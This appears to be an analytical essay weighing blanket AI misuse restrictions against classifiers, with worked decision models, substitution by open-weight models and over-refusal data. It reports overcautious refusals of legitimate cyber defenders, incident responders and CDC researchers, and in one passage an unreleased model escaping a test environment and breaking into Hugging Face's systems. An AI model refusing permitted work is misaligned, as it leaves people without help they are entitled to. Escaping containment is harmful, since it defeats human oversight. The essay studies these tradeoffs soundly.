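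α may well be that high. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, published when the weights came out in early November, reproduces Moonshot's comparison with other Chinese models on the same internal test. GLM-5.3 scored 57.1%, but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, more than Kimi K3.1 Pro did after the cuts. If attackers can run the DeepSeek model freely, removing the material from Kimi gained very little. On the other hand, the closed American models were ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro on both public tests of exploit writing that Moonshot reported. It scored 74.7 on ExploitBench, against 83 to 100 for them. Moonshot therefore seems to have met its aim of not extending the frontier, but the frontier it had in mind includes models whose developers can monitor and block attackers.

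That frontier also moves quickly. In July, British and American government testers examined Kimi K3 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3 did better than GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model, but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, and it helped with exploits without objection. The American models averaged about 76% on ExploitBench at the time. If Moonshot ran the benchmark in the same way, Kimi K3.1 Pro came close to that score three months later, even with the hacking material taken out.

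Removing knowledge from a model has one clear advantage over making it refuse, because a user can't restore the knowledge by altering a few weights. They would have to collect the material and train the model on it, which is difficult with a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed, far too much for a home computer. A criminal group could rent large enough machines, but an amateur probably wouldn't.

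### How soon a substitute arrives

α changes over time, because open-weight models keep catching up with the closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the delay as the number of days an open-weight model took to reach a score that a closed model had reached earlier. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. The Financial Times put the historical gap at six to twelve months.

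Suppose that harmful users have no substitute for the first 93 days after a closed model's release and a perfect one afterwards. The firm with the chemistry filter should then send everybody to the weaker model for three months and lift the restriction after that, when it would burden benign users without preventing any harm. If the firm instead used the average α over a year, about 0.75, a fallback with β at 0.2 and γ at 0.9 would have an adjusted r of 0.87. The filter would then wrongly seem to be the best policy, because the average describes neither period.

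Anthropic claimed in August that Fable 5 gave capabilities available nowhere else, and that claim may need rechecking. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 80.6 on BioMysteryBench, a biology test, and Anthropic's newer Fable 5.1 scored 81.6, according to a table reproduced by IT之家. This is weak evidence that open models have caught up in dangerous biology, because a general biology test is a poor measure of weapons capability and Fable 5.1 was tested with its fallback on, so a weaker model may have answered some of the questions. To find out, a developer would have to compare the models on the dangerous tasks with safeguards off.

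A restriction can also affect some attackers more than others. In a biosecurity strategy published in August, RAND (2026) notes that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone individual with few resources. Well-funded groups and states can work around such barriers, so RAND recommends detection and deterrence for them. Suppose amateurs account for 30% of the harm a restriction could prevent and organised groups for 70%. If 30% of the amateurs' harm and 95% of the groups' harm happens anyway, the overall α is about 0.76, and about 86% of the harm averted would have come from amateurs.

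That also affects how good a classifier has to be. Suppose this one flags 90% of the amateurs' harm, 10% of the groups' harm and 10% of benign use. Weighted by all harm, its H is 34%, and its window runs from 0.73 to 3.4. Weighted by the harm that a restriction can avert, H is 79%, and the window runs from 0.24 to 7.9. H is higher because most of the harm the classifier misses comes from people whom a refusal wouldn't have stopped. The same substitutes also multiply r by about four. A blanket restriction is therefore harder to justify, both because the window starts lower and because r is higher.

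Developers and governments can lower α by acting together. A fallback with an α of 0.9 isn't worth imposing when r is 1. If other developers imposed similar limits and α fell to 0.3, the fallback would bring r down to about 0.32. Examples of such steps include Moonshot's cuts and the export controls that China proposed in October on malware-generating AI and tools for finding software flaws. RAND warns that several of its own proposals would lose their effect if the United States acted alone. But nobody can recall weights that are already public, so a joint restriction can only limit what the next models add.

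### Where blocked users go

Critics of broad restrictions often say that these restrictions mainly drive harmless users to unrestricted models and don't hinder attackers, who already use such models. Bianco (2026) makes this case for cybersecurity in *The safety penalty*, a post on the blog of Talos, Cisco's security research group. He argues that refusals slow defenders down, that attackers can pick a model that doesn't refuse, and that open-weight models have closed most of the gap that once made hosted models worth the trouble. He advises security teams to track how often their model refuses and to keep an unrestricted one as a backup.

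Bianco's main example is an incident in July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face. The company's usual hosted model refused to help investigate, so its staff switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2, which delayed their response. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable had mistaken the reverse engineering for an attempted exploit. In this case, a restriction pushed an important benign user to an unrestricted model. But Hugging Face's business includes hosting open-weight models, and Bianco concedes that most organisations couldn't have switched so quickly.

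There is little evidence that many ordinary users respond to restrictions by switching to models stripped of their safeguards. People who threaten on social media to cancel a subscription often don't, and those who do cancel are likely to choose another hosted assistant, which has safeguards of its own. The 13 million downloads of stripped models show demand for them, but many of the downloaders may never have used a restricted service, and some presumably wanted the models for harmful purposes. When a biology answer was blocked on Fable 5, the most obvious substitute was the answer Opus 4.8 gave in the same conversation.

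The loss of benign users is not in itself an argument against a restriction. If they get an equally good answer elsewhere, they lose almost nothing and β is close to zero. The developer loses customers, which matters much less to a regulator than to the developer. Users are harmed more if they end up with something worse. One person complaining about Fable 5 recommended a free service that answers questions about vaccines and "natural cures", and a model without refusals will also answer a teenager who asks about planning a school shooting.

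The choice of policy depends on whether benign or harmful users can switch to substitutes more easily. For an outright refusal, γ is 1 and r is multiplied by β/(1−α), where β is the share of value that benign users still lose after switching and 1−α is the share of harm still prevented. The values below are invented.

| Who is affected | β | 1−α | r is multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups switch equally well | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
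| Incident responders and professional attackers | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Biology students and amateur poisoners | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.08 |

If both groups can switch models equally well, the best policy stays the same, but the choice of policy matters less and a costly classifier is harder to justify. Bianco's argument fits the second row. A security team responding to an incident has hours to find another model, and its employer may not allow it to use one, while an attacker can choose a model weeks in advance. Attackers still lose some capability without the best closed models, because open-weight models remain worse at writing exploits.

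People also keep trying to misuse closed models, which they would have little reason to do if free ones were just as good. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* cites the biology cases that Anthropic published in September, in which researchers kept using a monitored service until Anthropic detected them. But these cases can't show how many others had already switched to unmonitored models, and one of the platforms sent questions to a competitor's model whenever Claude refused. They are evidence that α was below 1, but not that it was low.

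The complaint is also more about F than about blanket restrictions. A weak classifier like the chemistry filter turns away 40% of the benign users in its area and a blanket restriction all of them, so both drive people to other models. If harmful users can switch easily and benign users can't, r may rise above the whole window, in which case the firm should drop the classifier as well as the blanket restriction.

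## Uneven benefits and who bears the errors

The formulas for F and the window use a single number, B, for the benign cost, which assumes that every harmless request is worth the same. Refusing someone curious about caterpillars then counts the same as refusing a security team responding to an attack. The harmless requests that look most like misuse often come from people whose work is closely related to it, and these people may need the answer far more than the average user. A classifier that flags few harmless requests can therefore still block a large share of the value of harmless use.

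### Weighting false positives by value

The correction to the model is small. Let B be the average value of a benign request, and let the value-weighted false-positive rate, Fᵥ, be the share of all benign value that lies in the requests the classifier flags. Restricting the flagged then has an average loss of π(1−H)L + (1−π)FᵥB. This is the earlier formula with Fᵥ in place of F, so the classifier is the best of the three policies when

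(1−H)/(1−Fᵥ) < r < H/Fᵥ.

Suppose a classifier has an H of 60% and flags 5% of benign requests. If all benign requests are equally valuable, it beats no restriction whenever r is below 12. But if the flagged 5% carries 30% of the benign value, that limit drops to 2. The lower end of the window also rises, from 0.42 to 0.57, because the users the classifier clears now hold less of the benign value, so restricting them too loses less value. If the flagged requests carried 60% of the value, the classifier would do no better than flagging at random, even though it flags harmful requests at 12 times the rate of harmless ones.

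These figures hold r fixed. Perhaps more often, a firm assumes everyone benefits as much as an ordinary user, then learns that the harmless users it flags get about eight times as much from an answer. It has therefore underestimated the average B, and its true r is about 35% higher than it thought. In terms of its original r, the classifier beats no restriction only below 1.5. The point below which the firm should restrict everybody is still 0.42, because the cleared users benefit exactly as much as it assumed. The discovery is a reason to restrict less and gives no reason to restrict everybody.

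Fᵥ can also be lower than F, because some harmless people who trigger a filter are joking or testing it and lose almost nothing from a refusal. A developer that knows only its refusal rate can't tell whether Fᵥ is higher or lower than F.

Differential access deals with this by accepting more risk from users who need the answer most. With L at 500, a question eight times as valuable as an ordinary one has a threshold probability of 1.6% instead of 0.2%. But the features that make a request valuable, such as a real exploit or a named pathogen, tend to raise its risk score too. So the developer usually has to find out who is asking, which brings back the burden of verification.

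### Refusals in a cyber-defence competition

The best direct evidence on who is affected by false positives comes from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which teams of American students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 single-turn conversations between these students and three language models. Every user was a legitimate defender, so every refusal was a false positive.

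The models refused 12.2% of the requests. The rate was 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for the open-weight Llama 3.3, all models from 2024. It varied much more by task:

| Task | Share of requests refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (closing off weak points in a system's settings) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
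| Log analysis | 0% |

A security team whose benign value was spread evenly over the first four tasks would have an Fᵥ of about 30%, two and a half times the overall rate. But nobody measured value. Campbell and colleagues call these tasks the most critical, which is plausible but is their own judgement. In their methods section they mention correlating each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but they don't report the result, which would have been the closest thing to a measure of how much refusals hurt the teams.

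The refusal rates are rough. In *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (2026), Campbell describes the 12.2% as outright refusals, but the figure also includes deflections and vague answers that avoid useful detail. An automatic detector counted all of these by searching for stock phrases such as "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", which a helpful answer about hardening a server might also contain. Such false matches could inflate the 43.8% in particular.

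Three of the researchers checked 200 responses by hand. They judged 35% to be refusals, while the detector had marked 50%, and the two agreed on 80% of responses. The researchers conclude that the published rates are upper bounds, but the sample can't be typical of the whole set, where the detector marked only 12.2%. These figures imply that the humans upheld about 65 of the 100 responses the detector had marked and found about five refusals among the other 100. If those proportions held across all the conversations, the overall rate would still be about 12%, though a third of the responses counted as refusals wouldn't be refusals. The rate for system hardening would fall to about 31%. This correction relies on only about five missed refusals, and the difference between tasks would probably remain after it.

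The models apparently refused requests whose subject resembled an attack, whatever words the students used, and a defender can hardly avoid that subject. Campbell and colleagues emphasise vocabulary. They listed eleven words associated with attacks, such as "exploit", "payload" and "shell", and the models refused 30.5% of the prompts that contained one, compared with 11.2% of the others. But these percentages imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 prompts contained a listed word, and that those prompts account for about one refusal in eight. In the paper's own prediction test, a classifier that used only the presence of attack words or a claim of authorisation predicted refusals with an AUC of 0.572, barely better than chance. One that used embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers, reached 0.827.

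The models refused students more often when they claimed to be authorised, rejecting 21.8% of prompts with a phrase such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side) and 11.6% of the rest. The rate fell to 13.7% when the researchers rewrote the prompts to remove such phrases, but if they reran only the refused prompts, as their wording suggests, some would have been answered on a second try anyway. Models may treat a claim of authorisation as a sign of a jailbreak, since attackers make the same claim. The samples are small, with about 130 prompts claiming authorisation. The highest rate in the paper, 50% for prompts with both an attack word and such a claim, is based on about ten prompts.

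The competition can't be used to estimate H because it had no harmful users. A model that often refused these students might also stop many attackers, so a firm can't use the study to decide whether to keep its classifier. Biology has some evidence on both rates. Wintermute (2026) found that many AI agents refused routine research tasks at least as often as tasks that concealed a hazard. For these agents, the window is closed even before anyone weights their errors by value.

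### Requests that matter for a few days

The value of a request also depends on its timing. An analyst studying an old intrusion can wait a week for an answer, but one whose network is under attack can't.

Hugging Face was in the second position in July 2026, when hosted models refused to help it investigate the break-in. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the investigation required submitting large volumes of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The staff switched to an open-weight model and still finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. They also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials in it, inside the company. They therefore lost much less than the full value of the work, but only because they had a substitute they could run themselves.

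In a second case, Claude's restrictions reportedly interfered with researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were working with information about a pathogen during an outbreak of hantavirus, a potentially fatal virus that people catch from rodents. The original source is a Wall Street Journal investigation of July 2026, summarised in Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots* and The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*. Neither summary gives the number of staff affected, the model they used, what they asked, how long the problem lasted or what Anthropic replied, so the disruption may have been minor or serious. The Journal also reported that OpenAI's executives have been reluctant to have models refuse large numbers of biology questions, because public-health workers and drug researchers rely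 on the models.

Even a few such requests can dominate Fᵥ. Suppose a model gets a million harmless biology questions worth 1 each, plus 50 worth 10,000 each from staff fighting an outbreak. A classifier that flagged only those 50 would have an F of only 0.005% but an Fᵥ of one third.

The CDC researchers' case supports trusted access arranged in advance rather than a blanket restriction on biology, which would have stopped them too. A developer can identify a national health agency much more easily than a freelance penetration tester, but an agency that applies when an outbreak begins may not get an answer until it is over.

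### Equal treatment

Two policies can also destroy the same total value but distribute the loss very differently. A mild blanket restriction takes a little from everyone, while a restriction targeted by a weak classifier takes a lot from the harmless people it flags. Many people would consider the second policy unfair.

The American legal scholar Frederick Schauer defends general rules in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). One of his examples is the rule that then forced American airline pilots to retire at 60 (Congress raised the age to 65 in 2007). Many pilots of 61 fly well and some of 50 shouldn't be flying, so the rule is wrong about many individuals. Schauer argues that testing each pilot would also rely on generalisation. A doctor who grounds a pilot over a heart reading relies on how people with similar readings have tended to fare, and this pilot might have been fine.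 The regulator is therefore choosing between coarser and finer generalisations, and the finer one isn't always better, because tests can be bad and examiners can misuse their discretion.

Schauer also argues that general rules serve equality because they treat unlike people alike. On this view, equal treatment partly means ignoring some differences between people, so a rule that ignores real differences can still treat them as equals.

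The first argument gives blanket restrictions less support than it seems to. If every decision about a person rests on a generalisation, the chemistry filter does nothing unusual when it blocks a student whose writing resembles a poisoner's. The retirement rule is also a crude classifier, which flags pilots by age. The argument does rebut the idea that targeting is automatically fairer because it looks at the individual, since a filter with an AUC of 0.64 provides very little information about the individual.

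The equality argument bears more directly on the choice, and the usual reply is that equal treatment ignores unequal need. If everyone's biology questions go to a weaker model, a schoolchild hardly notices but a virologist loses a research tool. Bianco makes a similar point about security, where guardrails that suit an ordinary office, and may even be welcome there, make an incident team lose time it can't get back. Defenders of a uniform rule can answer that someone has to decide whose need is greater, and that any procedure for deciding will favour people with credentials and patience.

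### Counting how much one person loses

A developer can account for concentrated losses when it models the choice between policies. Suppose two policies avert the same amount of harm. One moves everyone to a weaker AI model, so each benign user loses a fifth of the service's value. The other blocks everyone a classifier flags, including 5% of benign users, who lose all of it. For every 100 benign users, the losses add up to the full value of the service for 20 users under the first policy and 5 under the second, so simple addition favours the classifier.

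Adding up the losses assumes that one person losing everything is as bad as five people each losing a fifth. Someone who thinks concentrated losses are worse would put that number higher than five. The classifier shuts out one person for every 20 who would lose a fifth under the weaker model, so anyone whose number is above 20 should prefer the weaker model for everybody. Squaring each person's loss before adding, a simple way to give heavy losses more weight, puts the number at 25, which narrowly favors the weaker model.

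With an F of 40%, like the chemistry filter's, the break-even number is 2.5, so the blanket fallback harms benign users less even when their losses are simply added up. With an F of 0.5%, it is 200, and few people would give heavy losses that much weight. Concern about concentrated losses therefore changes the decision mainly for classifiers of middling quality, and only when the blanket restriction is milder than what flagged users face. If both policies are outright refusals, the blanket one imposes the heavy loss on everybody, so giving heavy losses extra weight cannot favour it.

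Losses are most concentrated when a classifier keeps wrongly flagging the same people. The competition results suggest this pattern, since a student assigned to hardening would have been refused all day while a teammate reading logs would have had no refusals. To detect it, a developer should measure both the share of benign requests the classifier flags and the number of benign users who lose most of the service.

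A blanket restriction doesn't always help wrongly flagged users. Suppose one benign user in 20 is a professional who loses 60% of the service's value on the weaker model, while everyone else loses 5%. Suppose also that the classifier wrongly flags exactly the professionals. The average loss among benign users is 3% if only flagged users are sent to the weaker model and 7.75% if everyone is. The professionals lose 60% either way, so the blanket restriction only makes the others worse off, which philosophers call levelling down. The case for sharing the burden is much stronger when the classifier wrongly flags people more or less arbitrarily from a group with similar needs.

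Sharing the burden of errors widely may still have a political benefit, because a restriction that annoys millions of people creates more pressure for a fix than one that affects a few thousand specialists. Fable 5's biology safeguards partly fit this pattern, since the August update eased restrictions for students and patients but not for professional biologists. However, Anthropic had a safety reason for treating the professionals' requests differently, so complaints may have had little to do with that decision.

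Being singled out can itself be a harm, which a blanket restriction avoids because it applies to everyone. If each wrongly flagged person suffers an extra loss s, the effect is the same as raising the false-positive rate from F to F(1 + s/B), and the window closes once that reaches H. For the chemistry filter, this happens when s is only half of B, the value of an answer, because 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6. A polite refusal in a chat probably doesn't hurt that much, but a warning that the user's question looks criminal might. For the strong classifier, with an H of 95% and an F of 0.5%, s would have to be 189 times the value of an answer. No refused question hurts anyone that much, but a wrongful ban that an employer hears about easily could.

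## Deciding when the harm rate is unknown

The best policy depends on r, which depends on the harm rate π and the harm loss L. For rare and severe misuse, developers have only rough guesses about both. If the plausible values of r run from below a classifier's window to above it, developers can't tell which of the three policies is best and need another way to decide.

### What estimates exist

Estimates of π vary widely, partly because people count different things. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that try to predict misbehaviour, takes about 8% of real chatbot queries to be malicious. At the other extreme, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that "hundreds" of users had asked ChatGPT how to make bioweapons or poisons, mostly poisons. If that meant 500 people out of 500 million, the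 rate would be one user in a million. That count includes only the users OpenAI knew about, and some of them may just have been curious. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, OpenAI suspended the accounts but reported none to the authorities, and the law doesn't require it to. Probably nobody investigated how many of these users meant harm.

Each figure needs its own L. A firm that combined the 8% with the damage from a bioweapon attack would conclude that it should block nearly everything.

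Measuring a rare rate directly also requires many labelled samples. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that the number needed for a given relative precision is inversely proportional to the rate. In its tests, a sample of 2,000 outputs from a model typically contained no failures. That result is compatible with any rate up to about 0.15%, so it can't distinguish one harmful case in 1,000 from one in 10,000.

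Economists distinguish uncertainty, which more data of the same kind would remove, from ambiguity, which would remain even with unlimited data. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) reviews methods for handling both. A developer's estimate of π involves both. Even a complete record of the developer's traffic would leave the ambiguity, because the record doesn't reveal who meant harm, so nobody can label the samples.

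For severe misuse, researchers turn to expert judgement. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the yearly chance that one person or a very small group causes an epidemic with an engineered virus. The scenario with AI help assumes that AI enables a further 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to make viruses as complex as influenza, that AI helps plan attacks, and that nobody adds safeguards. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters and biology experts about any human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage.

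| Event | Estimate from | Central estimate per year | Range | High end divided by low end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic from a lone attacker, no AI help | Righetti | 0.15% | 0.02% to 1.4% | 70 |
| The same, with AI help | Righetti | 1.0% | 0.15% to 13% | 87 |
| The same, with AI help | Righetti's 11 reviewers | 0.6% | 0.1% to 3.3% | 33 |
| Any large human-caused outbreak | Parry and colleagues | 0.3% | 0.005% to 1% | 200 |

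The first three ranges are 90% intervals. The last covers only the middle half of the respondents, so their full disagreement was wider still.

Cybercrime is much more common, but estimates of how much AI adds to it aren't much firmer. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, model nine kinds of attack and advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their experts' estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers and attempts, than for the probability that an attack succeeds. A developer needs those quantities to estimate π.

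### Deciding by the average

The simplest method is to assign a probability to each possible value of π and L and choose the policy with the smallest expected loss. The harm under each policy is proportional to πL, so only the average of πL matters (the average of π also affects the loss from restricting benign use, but hardly at all when harm is rare). A very wide range of possible values therefore doesn't by itself prevent a decision.

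Suppose B is 1, L is 3,000, and the firm runs the chemistry filter at its middle cutoff, where H = 0.6 and F = 0.4. It believes π is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, which puts r between about 3.3 and 0.33. The table gives the loss per request at each end of the range and two averages. The first treats all values of π in the range as equally likely, and the second treats every doubling of π as equally likely.

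| Policy | π = 1 in 10,000 | π = 1 in 1,000 | Average, equal values | Average, equal doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict nobody | 0.30 | 3.00 | 1.65 | 1.17 |
| Restrict everybody | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Filter | 0.52 | 1.60 | 1.06 | 0.87 |

The first average favours the blanket restriction and the second favours the filter. Both are reasonable ways to express ignorance about π, and the firm may have no grounds for preferring one. The main objection to expected loss is that it requires probabilities, and a weak classifier's window is so narrow that an arbitrary choice of probabilities can settle the decision.

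A developer can also set πL too low by using a median where the formula needs a mean. In Righetti's scenario with AI help, lone attackers cause 14,000 expected deaths a year, with a 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000. The 14,000 appears to be a median. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the mean is about 58,000, because a few very high possible values raise it. Using the median would then make πL about four times too low.

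Multiplying an average π by an average L can mislead in the other direction. Suppose two cases are equally likely. In the first, many of the misusers are pranksters, so π is 1 in 1,000 but L is only 1,000. In the second, π is 1 in 10,000 and L is 5,000. The average of πL is 0.75, which makes the filter narrowly the best policy. The product of the separate averages is 1.65, which would wrongly favour a blanket restriction.

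### Minimax regret

The economist Charles Manski has spent decades studying choices in which the planner has no credible probabilities, such as choosing between two medical treatments when the evidence leaves open which is better. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski 2026) defines an action's regret as how much worse its result is than the best action's, given how the world actually is. Under the minimax-regret rule, the planner chooses the action whose largest possible regret is smallest.

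In the example, if π is 1 in 10,000, restricting nobody is best, and the regret is 0.70 for the blanket restriction and 0.22 for the filter. If π is 1 in 1,000, the blanket restriction is best, and the regret is 2.00 for restricting nobody and 0.60 for the filter. A policy's regret is always greatest at one end of the range, so checking these two values is enough. The largest regrets are about 2.0 for no restriction, 0.70 for the blanket restriction and 0.60 for the filter. The weak filter has the smallest of these, so it is the safest choice by this rule, although it is best at neither end.

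Maximin is more pessimistic than minimax regret and ranks options only by their worst result. It favors the blanket restriction here because the restriction's loss never exceeds 1.

The firm can also hedge without a classifier. Manski shows that a planner who can treat some people one way and some another should split them, which limits the damage from either mistake. With only the two defaults available, his formula has the firm restrict a random 74% of requests, for a largest regret of 0.52, which is lower than the filter's. Blocking everything the filter flags and a random 35% of what it clears would reduce the largest regret to 0.39. If the firm can move the filter's cutoff, lowering it until the filter catches 74% of harmful questions and flags 56% of harmless ones would reduce it further, to 0.34. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, notes more generally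 that randomising can improve this rule's results because the planner no longer has to choose between extremes. However, two students who ask the same question might reasonably resent being treated differently by lottery.

The rule depends only on the ends of the range, which are often the least certain part of the estimate. If the upper end were 1 in 900 instead of 1 in 1,000, the filter's largest regret would rise to 0.73 and the firm should choose the blanket restriction.

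The ranking can also depend on options the firm would never choose. Suppose a law forbids leaving chemistry unrestricted. The filter is then the better of the two remaining policies when the harm rate is low, so the blanket restriction's largest regret falls to 0.48 while the filter's stays at 0.60. Removing the worst option switches the choice from the filter to the blanket restriction, which many decision theorists find hard to accept. Manski claims only that the rule finds a reasonable policy, not the optimal one.

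### A fixed limit on harm

A developer or regulator can instead set a maximum tolerable harm and require every policy to stay below it. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe a similar approach at Google DeepMind. They argue that developers have to act on incomplete evidence because they can't wait to observe severe harms before deciding how to prevent them. The developer then has to argue in detail that its safeguards reduce the risk to "adequate levels", and testers look for flaws in the argument. OpenAI's safety framework defines severe harm as damage of $100 billion, which Righetti's scenario of about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year would roughly reach.

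In the decision model, the limit requires the harm that gets through, π(1−H)L, to be at most some amount T. B does not affect whether a policy passes. From the policies that pass, the firm picks the one that burdens benign users least. With π at 1 in 1,000, L at 3,000 and a T of 0.1 per request, a classifier has to catch at least 96.7% of harmful questions, and the chemistry filter can do that only by blocking about 91% of harmless ones. Suppose that a tenth of harmful users write exactly like the most innocent student, so that no cutoff catches them without blocking everybody. Then at least 0.3 per request gets through at any cutoff that doesn't block everybody, and the firm has to impose a blanket restriction however valuable chemistry answers are.

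A limit is easy to explain and hard to weaken under commercial pressure. It also suits harms to people who don't benefit from the product, since many would object to weighing those people's lives against benefits to users, such as help with homework.

A limit T on harm per request doesn't avoid the problem of the unknown harm rate. According to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026), on the European Union's AI law, a cautious assessor can use the upper bound on a harm's probability, while one who wants to avoid unnecessary regulation can use the lower bound. In the example, the filter at its middle cutoff lets through harm of 0.12 per request if π is at the low end and 1.2 if it is at the high end, so with a T of 0.15 it passes at the low end and fails at the high end. A limit per request also allows a service with a thousand times the traffic to do a thousand times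 the harm, so a harm that looks negligible per interaction may be large over a whole population.

Limits can also be wasteful. If π is 1 in 10,000 and the limit T is 0.1, the filter narrowly fails because it leaves 0.12 in harm. A blanket restriction would prevent that harm but lose 0.6 in benign value.

Developers mostly set limits on what a model can do rather than on harm. Murray and colleagues object that nobody can then say how much the safeguards reduce risk, or whether they are sufficient. Shah and colleagues partly agree. Red-teaming can measure how hard it is to access a dangerous capability, but they think relating that difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

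The three methods agree when harm is severe enough. If L were 300,000 in the example, r would be below 0.04 across the whole range, so the blanket restriction would be the best policy at both ends and would have no regret. The filter at its middle cutoff would let through at least 12 in expected harm per request, so a T of 0.1 would also rule it out.

### What a blanket restriction hides

A developer can usually revise its policy later, so it should also consider what it would learn under each policy. Manski shows that if a treatment's results lie between 0 and 1 and a share p of the population received it, the data alone narrow its average result across the whole population to a range of width 1−p. If the treatment is unrestricted access to an AI system, p is zero under a blanket restriction, and the data rule out no average between 0 and 1. The developer can still see what people ask, at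 least until refused users stop asking, but not what they would have done with the answers.

Giving unrestricted access to a random sample of users would solve this, because the sample represents everyone else. Suppose the firm in the example considers the two ends of its range equally likely. The blanket restriction then has the lowest expected loss, 1.00 per request. If the firm knew π, it would restrict nobody in one case and everybody in the other, for an average loss of 0.65. Learning π would therefore reduce the expected loss by 0.35 per request for as long as the answer remains valid. Giving unrestricted access to a random 5% of traffic adds 0.03 per request to the expected loss. After a four-week trial, the reduction would exceed the added loss within days.

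This works for harms that show up quickly, such as fraud, whose victims complain, but not for engineered viruses, because a plot might take years and the first evidence could be an epidemic.

For such harms, a developer can study substitutes for real use. Active Site, a non-profit, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to complete tasks involved in making a virus. Of those with internet access only, 6.6% completed the three core tasks, compared with 5.2% of those who also had AI models, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. Parry and colleagues' respondents had predicted medians of 12% without AI and 27% with it. After seeing the results, they lowered their median estimate of the probability of a large outbreak from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range of their estimates narrowed notably. The trial tested models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about current ones. Respondents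 said that if a repeat found a success rate of 25% with AI and 5% without, their median estimate would be 0.7%.

Developers can also simulate release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 in simulated use based on its predecessor, GPT-5.2, to forecast how often the new model would misbehave. The forecasts beat estimates from deliberately difficult prompts in six of nine categories. Such simulations help predict a model's behavior but don't show what users intend.

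### Starting broad and paying for a better classifier

A developer with a new model and no good classifier for a dangerous area can delay the release, release with the area blocked, or release with it open. Suppose a classifier will take eight weeks and the area accounts for 5% of the model's benign value. Delaying loses eight weeks of that benign value, while blocking the area loses the equivalent of less than half a week. This is roughly why Anthropic launched Fable 5 with biology blocked.

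Whether to block an area or open it depends mainly on which mistake is easier to undo. A developer can lift a block in a day but can't retract instructions for a weapon, so it should start with a broad block where a single answer could do great damage. Where harm is frequent, small and visible, as with spam, it makes more sense to start open and tighten later because the developer learns the harm rate faster.

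The firm can decide to build the strong classifier from earlier (H = 0.95, F = 0.005) without settling the argument about π, because that classifier is the best policy at both ends of the range. Its loss per request is 0.02 at the low end and 0.16 at the high end, which is 0.28 and 0.84 less than the loss from the better default.

Whether building the classifier pays for itself depends on the firm's traffic and how long the classifier stays useful. Suppose the firm gets a million requests a week, values a benign answer at ten cents, and would spend $1 million on the classifier. It would save $28,000 to $84,000 a week and recover its money in 12 to 36 weeks. If building takes six weeks and an equally capable open-weight model arrives after 93 days, the lag Raschka measured, the classifier would be useful for about seven weeks and save at most about $600,000. A firm with a hundred times the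 traffic would recover the money in a few days. Small developers may therefore be right to keep a crude restriction until open-weight models make it pointless.

Better prediction costs money, and Perdomo notes that it also intrudes on privacy because it usually comes from collecting more information about each person. For a misuse classifier, that could mean identity checks or longer storage of conversations.

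### Review dates and conditions for narrowing

Blanket restrictions tend to stay in place after the reasons for them are gone. If a developer lifts one and an attack follows, it will probably be blamed, whereas the loss from keeping the restriction is spread thinly over many users. Keeping the restriction also produces no evidence that it has become unnecessary. A developer or regulator can counter this by setting a review date and stating in advance what would lead it to narrow the restriction.

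The first condition can be a classifier's measured performance. A classifier beats a blanket restriction when (1−H)/(1−F) is below r. At the highest harm rate in the example's range, r is 0.33, so a classifier that flags 10% of benign requests has to catch at least 70% of harmful ones. The firm could announce this standard and test the classifier with fresh attacks from people who didn't help build it. The standard is cautious because any lower harm rate would raise r and make the standard easier to meet.

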